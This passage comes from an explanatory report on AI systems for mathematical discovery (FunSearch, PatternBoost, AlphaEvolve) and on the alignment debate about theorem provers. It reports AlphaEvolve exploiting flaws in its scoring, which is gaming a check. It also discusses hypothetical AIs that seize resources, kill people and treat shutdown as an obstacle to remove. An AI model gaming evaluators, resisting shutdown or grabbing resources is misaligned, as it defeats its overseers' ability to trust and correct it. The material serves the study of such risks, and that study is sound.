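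Lehman and Stanley reply that goal-directed search did no better in the open maze, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs. They also found that novelty search can still work with a detailed description of behavior. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run in the closed maze, which gave 400 numbers to compare, novelty search did about as well as before. They attribute this to the algorithm trying simple networks before complex ones, so that it finds orderly behavior before chaotic behavior. For domains with too few natural limits, they suggest letting candidates breed only if they meet some minimum standard.

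These replies show that novelty search can cope with some large spaces, but not that it would find worthwhile mathematics. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that it could keep producing ever more complex robots that finish in slightly different places, which people would find underwhelming. They don't claim that novelty search is generally better than pursuing objectives.

### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a reward that excludes this kind of empty novelty. In his theory, an agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets the agent's curiosity reward in proportion to the number of bits it saves:

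reward ∝ bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

For example, writing out the first thousand square numbers takes about 5,500 digits. An agent that notices the pattern can replace them with a one-line rule, and earns a large reward. It earns nothing more from the same list afterward, because it can't shorten the list any further. It would also earn almost nothing from 5,500 random digits, because they have no pattern to find, even though they are new. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large reduction in length a discovery, and his example is the law of gravity, which compresses observations of many falling objects.

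Schmidhuber's framework has some appeal as a standard for mathematics because it favors a theory that unifies many known facts over another isolated fact, and it doesn't require anyone to name the theory in advance. However, it measures only what is new to one learner, and a short encoding of the facts so far may not be useful to anyone else. The framework also doesn't specify which compressor or learning algorithm to use, and no method can find the shortest encoding in every case.

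Schmidhuber's proposal still involves planning. The agent chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward, so it should accept a week of little reward if it expects a breakthrough at the end. Its reward also depends on what it observes, which its actions can affect. Such an agent in the physical world would have a goal about the world, and more data or computing power could help it.

### FunSearch and the cap-set problem

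Novelty search and compression progress are attempts to search without a fixed problem, whereas the systems that produced new mathematics from 2023 onward worked on fixed problems without a plan for solving them. The first was Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied to cap sets in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

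A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2 there are nine possible lists, and the largest cap sets contain four of them, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. When FunSearch appeared, mathematicians knew the answer only up to n = 6.

The DeepMind team wrote a simple program that builds a cap set by adding one list at a time. It always takes the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. They left it to FunSearch to write the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gave every list the same priority. FunSearch works as follows:

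1. Choose two priority functions from a stored population, favoring those that are short and score well.
2. Show them to a language model, the worse one first, and have it write the next version.
3. Run the new function and count the lists in the resulting cap set. That count is the score.
4. Discard the function if it fails or takes too long. Otherwise, add it to the population.

FunSearch divides its population of functions into separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from one of the remaining islands.

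FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, where the largest previously known had 496. The method needed about a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The result is a short program, so people could read it and work out a description of the set by hand.

Reading the programs also improved another result. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the best proven lower bound for C was 2.2180. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by finding a better way to combine small cap sets into large ones. The team noticed that the winning program treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. Restricting the search to solutions with that kind of symmetry raised the bound to 2.2202.

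FunSearch reached both results without planning a route to them. Its language model wrote one function at a time, was given at most two earlier ones, and had no access to the rest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model made much use of information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. It may have planned a few lines ahead within a function, but no part of the system represented functions that would be written in later generations. The goal concerned only the size of a set, and it came from the scoring program, which people wrote, and from the people who read the output and narrowed the search.

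### PatternBoost

In *PatternBoost*, Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024) used a small neural network trained from scratch instead of a language model that could already write code. They explain the method with a problem whose answer is known, which is to find the largest number of lines that can connect 20 points if no three of the points are all joined to one another. The maximum is 100, reached only by splitting the points into two groups of ten and joining every point in one group to every point in the other.

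A crude local search first added random edges to a graph until it could add no more without making a triangle. Out of 40,000 attempts, most ended with around 66 edges, and the best two had 99. The network then trained on the top quarter of these graphs and generated 100,000 more like them, of which about 37,000 were usable. Local search repaired and extended these, and 46 of them reached 100 edges. After five more rounds, the network produced almost only bipartite graphs, in which the points split into two groups and every edge joins one group to the other.

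The local search looks only one line ahead, and the network only imitates earlier successes, but together they found a pattern spanning the whole graph. They depend on each other, and without the local search, the best graph after fifty rounds had 48 lines.

PatternBoost's best-known result is about removing edges from the six-dimensional cube, which has 64 corners, while keeping every corner within six steps of every other. A conjecture from about 30 years earlier implied that at least 82 edges have to remain. PatternBoost disproved it by finding a way to keep only 81.

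It did less well on graphs without squares, where no four points form a closed loop. It matched the known maximum for every size up to 30 points, but for 40 points it reached only 117 lines, 10 short of the maximum.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May, is a larger version of FunSearch. It can rewrite whole files of code and uses stronger language models, so it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It can evolve programs that search for an object as well as programs that build one directly. Each search program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, so one call to the language model can set off millions of quick trials.

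According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. It also searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer scalar multiplications, and it matched the record for 38 of 54 sizes and beat it for 14. The method it found for 4 × 4 complex matrices uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

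In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. They concluded that it is good at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

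People's knowledge made a large difference. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues wanted small sets with a certain geometric property in a number system with q elements. The best known sets had about q² − q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets only about q log q points smaller than the full q². When the researchers told it that the better size was possible, without saying how, it immediately began to save a multiple of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result. Here a distant target helped the search, contrary to what the maze might suggest. This may be because the language model already knew a great deal of mathematics, so the target could indicate which ideas to try.

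AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in its scoring. If the evaluator checked a condition at only some points, for instance, the search could find an object that satisfied the condition at those points but not elsewhere. Selection alone can produce this, as it did when one of Eurisko's heuristics took credit for other discoveries.

The score also keeps the search within mathematics, because people supply an evaluator that measures only mathematics. Google used the same system outside mathematics to make its data centers and AI training more efficient.

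### How much does the evolution contribute?

Several successors in 2026 are much simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. Its system makes one call to a language model per round and keeps no population of programs.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, removed selection by score from the search. They had a language model write a batch of programs, then write more after seeing a random sample of those that had run without errors. They used scores only to pick the best program at the end. With a budget of $20 per problem, this method did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on four of them.

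How people set up the problem mattered more. For one inequality, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, the same improvement AlphaEvolve had made. They then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. They describe current systems as open-ended only in a confined sense, because people choose the search space and the systems don't change it.

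Other work from 2026 also shows how much of the work people still do. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that guided AlphaEvolve well. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls a search for large cubes within a network of permutations. He and his colleagues chose the question, and AlphaEvolve found an excellent program overnight, which they then needed several days to understand.

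These systems are therefore good evidence that a search can find a new construction without planning the steps that lead to it. They are weak evidence about open-ended discovery, since people still choose the problems. They also don't show that blind variation is enough, because the language models learned from code and mathematics that people wrote with goals in mind.

### Graded and all-or-nothing scores

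All of these successes depended on a score that rises gradually. A cap set of 500 lists scores higher than one of 499, so the search can keep it and build on it, but a proof that lacks one step may score zero.

In the earlier example of a proof with 20 steps and 10 choices at each step, a program could finish in at most 200 attempts if its score went up by one for every correct step. If the score stayed at zero until the proof was complete, the program might have to try all 10^20 paths. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they didn't see how to provide a rich enough score.

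Even for constructions, the form of the score matters. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which doesn't change when two cylinders move closer together without meeting.

A similar score is harder to find for proofs. One could count the statements that remain to be proved, but a good step may replace one hard statement with five easier ones, so the count would rise even though the proof had progressed. An accurate value function would avoid this problem.

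Some constructions are themselves proofs. PatternBoost's cube with 81 edges refuted a conjecture, and anyone can check it. Similarly, a larger cap set can raise the lower bound on C above 2.2202, but no example can lower the upper bound of 2.756, because that bound applies to every possible cap set.

To prove general claims, Georgiev and colleagues had to combine AlphaEvolve with other systems. They used it to look for small sets that contain a line in every direction, in number systems with a prime number of elements. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for infinitely many primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

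## The dispute over theorem provers in AI alignment, 2014 to 2024

The searches described so far could only propose programs, graphs or equations, so none could acquire more computers to get a better result. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known warning about AI and mathematics. He imagined an AI whose only final goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. To get more computing power, it turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and kills everyone in the process.

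The idea is older than the book. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry in an AI alignment wiki, tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and points to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

### A mathematical subject, a goal about the world

EQP also had a well-known open problem as its target, but it would never have tried to take over a second workstation. Bostrom's agent differs because its goal, though mathematical in subject, is an event in the world, namely that the agent finds out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. No agent can affect whether the hypothesis is true. It can only bring about a proof, or its own certainty, at some time and place, and more computers would help with that.

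The example also assumes that the agent understands how its actions affect matter, can carry out those actions, and has no limit on the time or resources it uses.

A modest goal does not limit how much an agent will do to reach it. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, includes his example of an agent that only wants to make ten paperclips. If the agent is 99.9% sure that it has made ten, better counting equipment might raise this to 99.99%. That increase is worth 0.0009 on a scale where certainty is worth 1, and stopping adds nothing, so the agent builds the equipment. An agent that had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could keep checking it for errors for the same reason. If each action also lowered the agent's score, it would stop once the reduction exceeded the gain.

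Grace suggests that a short horizon would also make it less worthwhile to invest in infrastructure. For example, suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a proof with its present computers. It could instead spend 50 days building computers that raise the chance to 10% a day. If a proof is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per day, searching right away is worth about 0.09 and building first about 0.56. With γ = 0.9, searching right away is worth about 0.010 and building first only 0.003. The more short-sighted agent doesn't build the computers, but it also has little reason to start on a proof that would take months.

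The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes, objected to such scenarios, arguing that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bostrom's example stipulates the goal, so Pinker's objection does not refute it but does raise the question of whether training a system to prove theorems would give it such a goal.

### Ngo's prover and Yudkowsky's reply

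Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this question in a text conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected that once one group had built a dangerously powerful AI, many others could do the same within three months to two years. He thought someone would have to use an early system for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from destroying the world. Ngo hoped that AIs could first help people work out how to make AI safe. He regarded this as solving an intellectual problem rather than achieving an outcome in the world, and theorem proving was his clearest example of the difference.

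Ngo imagined an AI that learns to prove theorems by competing with a system that sets it problems. He expected that it could become far better than any human without goals about the world. The goal would be in the training signal and would concern only mathematics. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could do a range of reasoning tasks with little sign of pursuing goals. He also argued that human intelligence developed in people who had to survive, compete and relearn what their parents knew, so it might come with drives that training on mathematics would not encourage.

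Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was probably underestimating how much these abilities have in common. People prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people. An AI that learned to prove theorems well might likewise acquire abilities that apply to making axes and dealing with people. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would almost certainly enable it to drive blue ones.

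This is a reasonable argument about ability, but it doesn't show that the prover would have a goal about the world. A system that can drive blue cars may never try to drive one. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said his concern was how little would have to change inside the system for it to start trying. His argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a very capable prover might be only a small modification away from something dangerous.

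He also made a substantial concession, using the ABC conjecture as his example. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c. According to the conjecture, the product is only rarely much smaller than c. In 3 + 125 = 128, one of the rare cases, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. (Shinichi Mochizuki had announced a proof in 2012, but many number theorists did not accept it.)

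Yudkowsky thought a "shallow mind" might be able to prove the conjecture. It would practice against itself to memorize a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns, then use them with a very deep search to make up for its lack of deep understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

Ngo said he had meant something stronger, a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps nothing else. Yudkowsky thought an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level, so his concession does not cover the mind Ngo described.

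The two held similar views on formal proof, though. Yudkowsky said that "human math is very much about goals", since people prove lemmas in order to prove theorems. He thought a prover built on something like GPT-3 would still need an outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. But that program might not have to reason about itself, so he found it plausible that a superhuman formal prover could be built without being an agent, and much more easily than other superhuman systems. He also expected skill at theorem proving to generalize relatively slowly to taking over the world.

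### Why science is harder to confine

Ngo was mainly interested in AI that does science, including research on AI safety, and Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that science differs from proving theorems in several ways. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. Yudkowsky added that designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because it means looking for a setup whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses.

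He thought that an AI that only analyzed data it had no part in collecting, such as results from a particle collider, would be more dangerous than one that did mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than one that did active science.

Yudkowsky also suggested a more direct way that skill in mathematics could carry over to reasoning about the world. He said that people doing mathematics use the same ability that scientists need to infer the causes of what they observe. If mathematics requires that ability, a good enough prover would already have part of what a scientist needs. He offered this only as a possibility and did not say which part of mathematics requires the ability. Even if he was right, having the ability would not give the prover a goal.

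Ngo thought that training could limit how long a system pursues a goal. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that systems can exceed such limits. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had been trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked on passages of about 4,000, and said he would not have been surprised if it had worked on passages ten times longer still.

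Ngo's proposal would suit short proofs better than long ones. Wiles took eight years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and an AI that lost its goal after a week could contribute to a project of that length only if people or a harness kept supplying the goal.

### Is the danger in the planner or in the plan?

Three days later the conversation turned to consequentialism. Yudkowsky described the kind of search he had in mind as looking for an input x that makes

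score(result(x))

high, where one function gives the result of x and another scores that result. He applied this very broadly. A cat catches mice in many different surroundings, so something about the cat effectively searches for movements that end with a caught mouse. Much of that search took place earlier, as evolution and experience adjusted the cat's brain.

Ngo asked about a poet who plans only a few words ahead and still produces a highly polished poem. Yudkowsky replied that planning is just one way for a search to succeed, and that a strong enough search is dangerous however it works. He imagined a machine with no mind that somehow outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. It would output actions that kill its builders if that would lead to more paperclips.

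Yudkowsky's formula also describes proof search. In proof search, x is a sequence of proof steps, the result is the proof checker's output, and the score is 1 if the checker accepts the proof. For the paperclip machine, the result is everything that happens in the world after x. A stronger proof search finds more proofs, but it finds ways to influence people only if the result function includes people.

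Ngo then proposed a system that makes plans for hypothetical situations and never acts on them. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he said that if someone described the real world to the system as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. A prover that works only on formal statements is less exposed to this, because nobody has a formal description of the world to give it.

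Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated the conversation and later summarized part of the argument as "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". A plan that would make almost anyone rich, whatever their competitors did, would have to include ways of noticing problems and getting back on course. Soares argued that this makes the plan powerful regardless of what produced it. It also makes safety difficult, because the plan would correct for people's attempts to stop it as it would for other problems.

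Soares's argument doesn't apply to a finished proof, because no event can make a valid proof invalid or require its readers to adjust it. It could apply to a long search for a proof, if the system has to deal with failing software, limited computing time or people who want to end the project.

Soares thought the main disagreement was about how far shallow systems could go. He had been surprised by how much GPT-3 could do, but he still expected that such systems would neither save nor destroy the world. He expected the real difficulties to begin when AIs could make deep, coherent plans, and he supposed that Ngo considered this kind of sudden change less likely.

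### Would proving any theorem save the world?

In a conversation later published online, Yudkowsky said several times that if a machine-checkable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would make that proof the priority. A reader then asked whether making AI safe could be stated as such a theorem. The reader imagined asking a prover for a method of choosing actions and a proof that the method had certain safety properties.

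Soares replied by looking at what the method would have to do. Write it as a function

f: (A → O) → A

The function f takes a description of which outcome in O follows from each action in A, and it returns an action. An f that always returns the best action is trivial, because it simply compares all the actions. An f that finds a good action with limited computing would be harder to find, but it would still need the description, and Soares argued that much of the difficulty lies in obtaining one. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of the universe. A practical description would have to leave out most of the detail, and someone would still have to calculate what each action leads to and how good the result is.

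Yudkowsky gave the example of a theorem that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. He said that anyone who could state it would already have done "250% of the work" of aligning the AI.

On this reply, people might build a safe superhuman prover but would not know what to ask it. Soares allowed that some simple mathematical question might matter enormously, but he had not heard of anyone close to finding one. Neither he nor Yudkowsky considered at length whether many ordinary theorems could together make a large difference, for example by speeding up other research. Their objection is strongest if the world needs a single decisive act, which Yudkowsky assumed and Ngo accepted only for the sake of discussion.

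### From chess to the galaxy

In another sequel, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most plans likely to cure cancer would involve acquiring resources. He also argued that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. Someone who asked an AI for such plans would have to search through a huge number of harmful ones.

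Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks:

- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solve the Riemann hypothesis
- found a billion-dollar company
- cure cancer
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

Wentworth's argument has the same form in each case. It clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo thought it very likely failed for the poem, guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to accept it for the galaxy. He wanted to know what made the argument start to work somewhere in between.

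One answer was that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. On this view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but separate from the real world, while founding a large company is hard and closely involves it. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty rather than at a level ten times higher.

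Another commenter pointed out that even chess is isolated only for a program that knows nothing else. A person told to win at chess by any means would get a copy of a strong chess engine, and a powerful general AI might look for computers or interfere with its opponents. Ngo didn't dispute this, but replied that a highly capable agent might do undesirable things when given almost any task, so its behavior is little evidence of how the first system able to do a particular task would behave.

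In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent agent told to settle the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. Even if such an agent would do this, the first AI to prove the hypothesis need not resemble it. Ngo noted that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis. He attributed this to human intelligence being better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics, but an AI could have the opposite strengths.

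### Plans that contain a reasoner

Soares also argued that hard tasks need something like an agent because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down a full plan in advance. Suppose a plan for curing a disease involves 50 experiments, each with two possible results. A complete plan would have to cover up to 2^50 sequences of results, about a million billion. A much shorter plan is "do the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next". But that plan includes a reasoner who carries it out, so anyone who receives it has to trust the reasoner and can't simply check the plan.

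Mathematical research also depends on results that nobody can foresee. In 1986, Wiles could not have written down what he would do if Flach's method failed. A complete plan for finding a hard proof would therefore also contain a reasoner, which is a good reason to expect that proving hard theorems requires something that responds to obstacles. But the reasoner is no longer needed once the proof is found. People can check the proof in Lean without running the system that found it or knowing what else that system might do. A cure for cancer that required constant decisions by an AI would not have this advantage.

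Some participants in a later discussion doubted that a reasoner must want the final outcome. People could ask an AI at each step which action would do most for their goal, and ask again when circumstances changed. Another participant gave the example of a person rating an AI's work every hour by how much it seemed to help with a six-month project. The AI would have a horizon of an hour, and only the person would have the six-month goal. The participant acknowledged that this system might perform worse than one trained directly on the final result.

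### Long tasks and "wanting"

That discussion followed Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). People had begun to point out that language models didn't seem to want much, and to ask when those who had expected AI to pursue goals would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

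Soares defined wanting by behavior alone. A system wants an outcome, in his sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares argued that long tasks in a surprising world require this kind of persistence, and that a system good at removing obstacles would eventually treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

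He also argued that the system might not want what its trainers intended. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting good food and friends who admire them instead, as their use of birth control shows.

Soares's chess example shows that a system can want something, in his sense, without resisting shutdown. A strong chess program wins however its opponent plays, so by his definition it wants checkmate. But it doesn't resist being switched off, because it represents only positions on the board. A prover that kept returning to its target after failed attempts would want a proof in the same sense. To resist a shutdown, it would also have to represent the shutdown and be able to do something about it. Soares expects this because long tasks take place in a large and surprising world, which is true of engineering but not of every search for a proof.

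Paul Christiano, a former head of language-model alignment at OpenAI, replied that the post confused two meanings of wanting. A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around obstacles to X, and if it is then asked how to achieve Y, it will do the same for Y. Such a system satisfies Soares's definition of wanting, but the user can change its goal by changing the question. Arguments about AI risk require a goal that the system keeps when people try to change it.

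Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to have such goals, but for a different reason. He thought that a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is particularly likely to have the reward itself, or something that usually goes with it, as a goal. On his account, how broadly a prover had been trained and rewarded would matter more than how long its proofs take.

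A defender of Soares answered that a system whose goals people can see and choose still wants things, and that the post had claimed only that. He agreed that such a system would be fairly safe, but doubted that AIs would stay that transparent as developers used more reinforcement learning to train them. Both sides could therefore accept that an AI able to prove a very hard theorem would pursue the proof persistently, and still disagree about whether its users could redirect it.

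Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, later reviewed the post critically. He agreed that success at long tasks and goal-directed behavior go together, but listed three ways this might not be dangerous. The AI might want to act with integrity as well as finish the task. It might not want to betray people in new situations. Or people might stay involved and not build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own.

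### Obstacles and outcomes

Barnett and Gillen (2024) gave the most formal version of the argument in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They consider tasks that have new and varied obstacles and a vast number of possible action sequences, very few of which succeed. People can describe success at such a task but not the steps that lead to it. The paper's examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

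Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI can't memorize a response to every obstacle, because there are too many. It is more efficient for the AI to represent the target outcome and work out a response to each obstacle as it arises, which also lets it handle kinds of obstacle that were absent from its training. They conclude that an AI capable of tasks with so many obstacles will behave approximately like a consequentialist, though it may also follow constraints and need not pursue its goal perfectly.

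They define a consequentialist goal by the condition

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the AI's early actions, s for a later state, and g for whether the AI achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another, and ε is a small number. The condition means that once you know the later state, you learn almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded by knowing how it got there. The goal "Have ten paperclips by Friday" meets this condition, but "Never tell a lie" does not, because you need to know what the AI did along the way.

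A goal of finding a proof also fits the formula, since Lean's kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how anyone found it. Its variable s can be a file of proof steps as well as a state of the physical world. But Barnett and Gillen separately define a future outcome as a state of the real world, and their warnings about AIs seizing resources depend on that definition. A prover's goal might not meet that definition, so the warnings might not apply to provers.

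Wiles faced both mathematical and social obstacles in proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His approach through Iwasawa theory failed, and he needed Katz to check his argument in secret. An AI working only in Lean would meet mathematical obstacles. One that had to obtain computing time or explain its results would also meet social ones. Barnett and Gillen note that a mathematical AI might have to invent new ways of communicating very complicated results to people.

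Barnett and Gillen's argument also overlooks trial and error, which is how EQP solved the Robbins problem. EQP tried a great many short equations, without memorized responses to obstacles and without using its goal to choose steps. They could fairly answer that this problem lacked the variety they have in mind. Whether this kind of trial and error can also replace goal-directed reasoning in a proof that draws on many areas of mathematics is an empirical question.

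### Predictions that later evidence could check

Few of these claims came with dates or agreed tests, but several have consequences for what AI provers should be like.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Ngo: a prover can far surpass people without goals about the world | Whether very strong provers with access to tools try to gain resources or avoid shutdown |
| Yudkowsky: wide memory and deep search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach | Whether such a proof recombines known methods or needs new concepts |
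| Yudkowsky: a language model would need an outer program to direct its search | Whether a model can find long proofs without one |
| Yudkowsky: skill at proving theorems overlaps with skill at other tasks | Whether training on mathematics alone improves unrelated abilities |
| Ngo: an AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis without being a misaligned agent | The system behind the Lean proof released in November 2026, and how it behaved |
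| Soares: success at long tasks goes with wanting | Whether systems that work longer are also harder to redirect |
| Barnett and Gillen: varied new obstacles require pursuit of an outcome | Whether a process that doesn't use its goal to choose steps can solve such problems |

Soares also proposed a test of deeper originality. Developers could remove every discussion of an important insight from a model's training data and see whether the model comes up with it anyway. His example was an idea from AI alignment, but the test would also work for a mathematical concept.

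In one of the few dated forecasts in the dispute, a critic of Soares gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AIs could write novels that readers would prefer to a randomly chosen bookstore novel at least half the time. He was 85% confident that, if they could, AIs as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody had defined "tool-like", which was the point in dispute.

A theorem prover's good behavior may reveal little about its goals. A program that can only output Lean tactics has no way to acquire a computer, so the fact that it never does so is not evidence about its goals. Agents that can run programs, use the internet or ask for more resources while they work on a theorem are more informative. But even those agents could seek computing power only because their users told them to finish the proof. To distinguish this from a goal of their own, researchers would have to see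 what the agents do when the users change the task or tell them to stop.

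## Designs for discovery without goals, 2016 to 2026

A prover's good behavior may reveal little about its goals, so some researchers have looked for designs without goals. Such a system might only estimate which statements are true, be judged only on its next step, copy mathematicians, or explain and predict without acting. None of these designs needs a long-term objective, but each needs a source of questions, experiments and lemmas.

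### Betting on unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory can't handle uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a reasoner with limited computing power could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and each day the reasoner sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Imaginary traders buy and sell at these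 prices, each following a strategy that a reasonably fast program can compute. Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for ever larger n. About one share in ten would pay $1, so a trader who kept buying would gain 5 cents per share on average, forever. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents, assuming there is no fast way to predict the digits. Or suppose a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out only $1. The sum of the two prices must therefore approach $1, and other rules of probability emerge in the same way.

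*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a simpler market, which paid out only when someone proved a statement, would have prices that measure provability instead of truth. Logical induction values a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" consistent with what the slow process has proved so far. A statement that nobody can ever prove or refute can therefore keep a price between $0 and $1.

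Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets their criterion. It runs through a list of trading programs, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices that leave the traders as a group almost no profit. The algorithm is a selection process, because traders whose bets succeed gain money, which gives them more influence over the prices. As with Levin's universal search, nobody has to know in advance which program is good.

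A logical inductor learns many patterns long before the slow deductive process that supplies its theorems can prove them, so it could in principle identify conjectures that are probably true. However, it doesn't choose what to prove. The theorems arrive in an order it doesn't control, and most of the statements it assigns probabilities to are of no interest to anyone. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it is "not a decision-making algorithm" and doesn't decide what to think about.

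A mathematician could still use it to choose lemmas. Its statements can describe computations, so it could estimate the probability that a particular prover will finish within a million steps when started from a given lemma. That probability could serve as a value function. The goal would then belong to the mathematician who chose the theorem and to the search that used the probabilities, and it would concern only mathematics. Nobody could do this in practice, because the algorithm uses computing time very inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

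### Training on the next step

Language model training seems close to myopic training, which rewards each step only for its immediate result. In the first and longest stage, models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text and get a score for each prediction.

But this training isn't fully myopic. A language model keeps its internal results for earlier words and uses them to predict later ones, so training adjusts what the model computes at one word partly according to how much it helps with the words that follow. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two possible effects. In "pre-caching", the model does work at one word that is useful only for later words. With "breadcrumbs", the work that best predicts the next word also happens to help later on. A model learned to pre-cache on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary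 text, breadcrumbs explained more of the results, but pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

One can make training fully myopic by preventing later words from influencing earlier computation. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* suggests that this might make a model safer or easier to understand, since everything it computes at a given word would serve to predict the next one. The model might still look ahead, because predicting the next line of a proof that someone planned may require working out where the proof is going.

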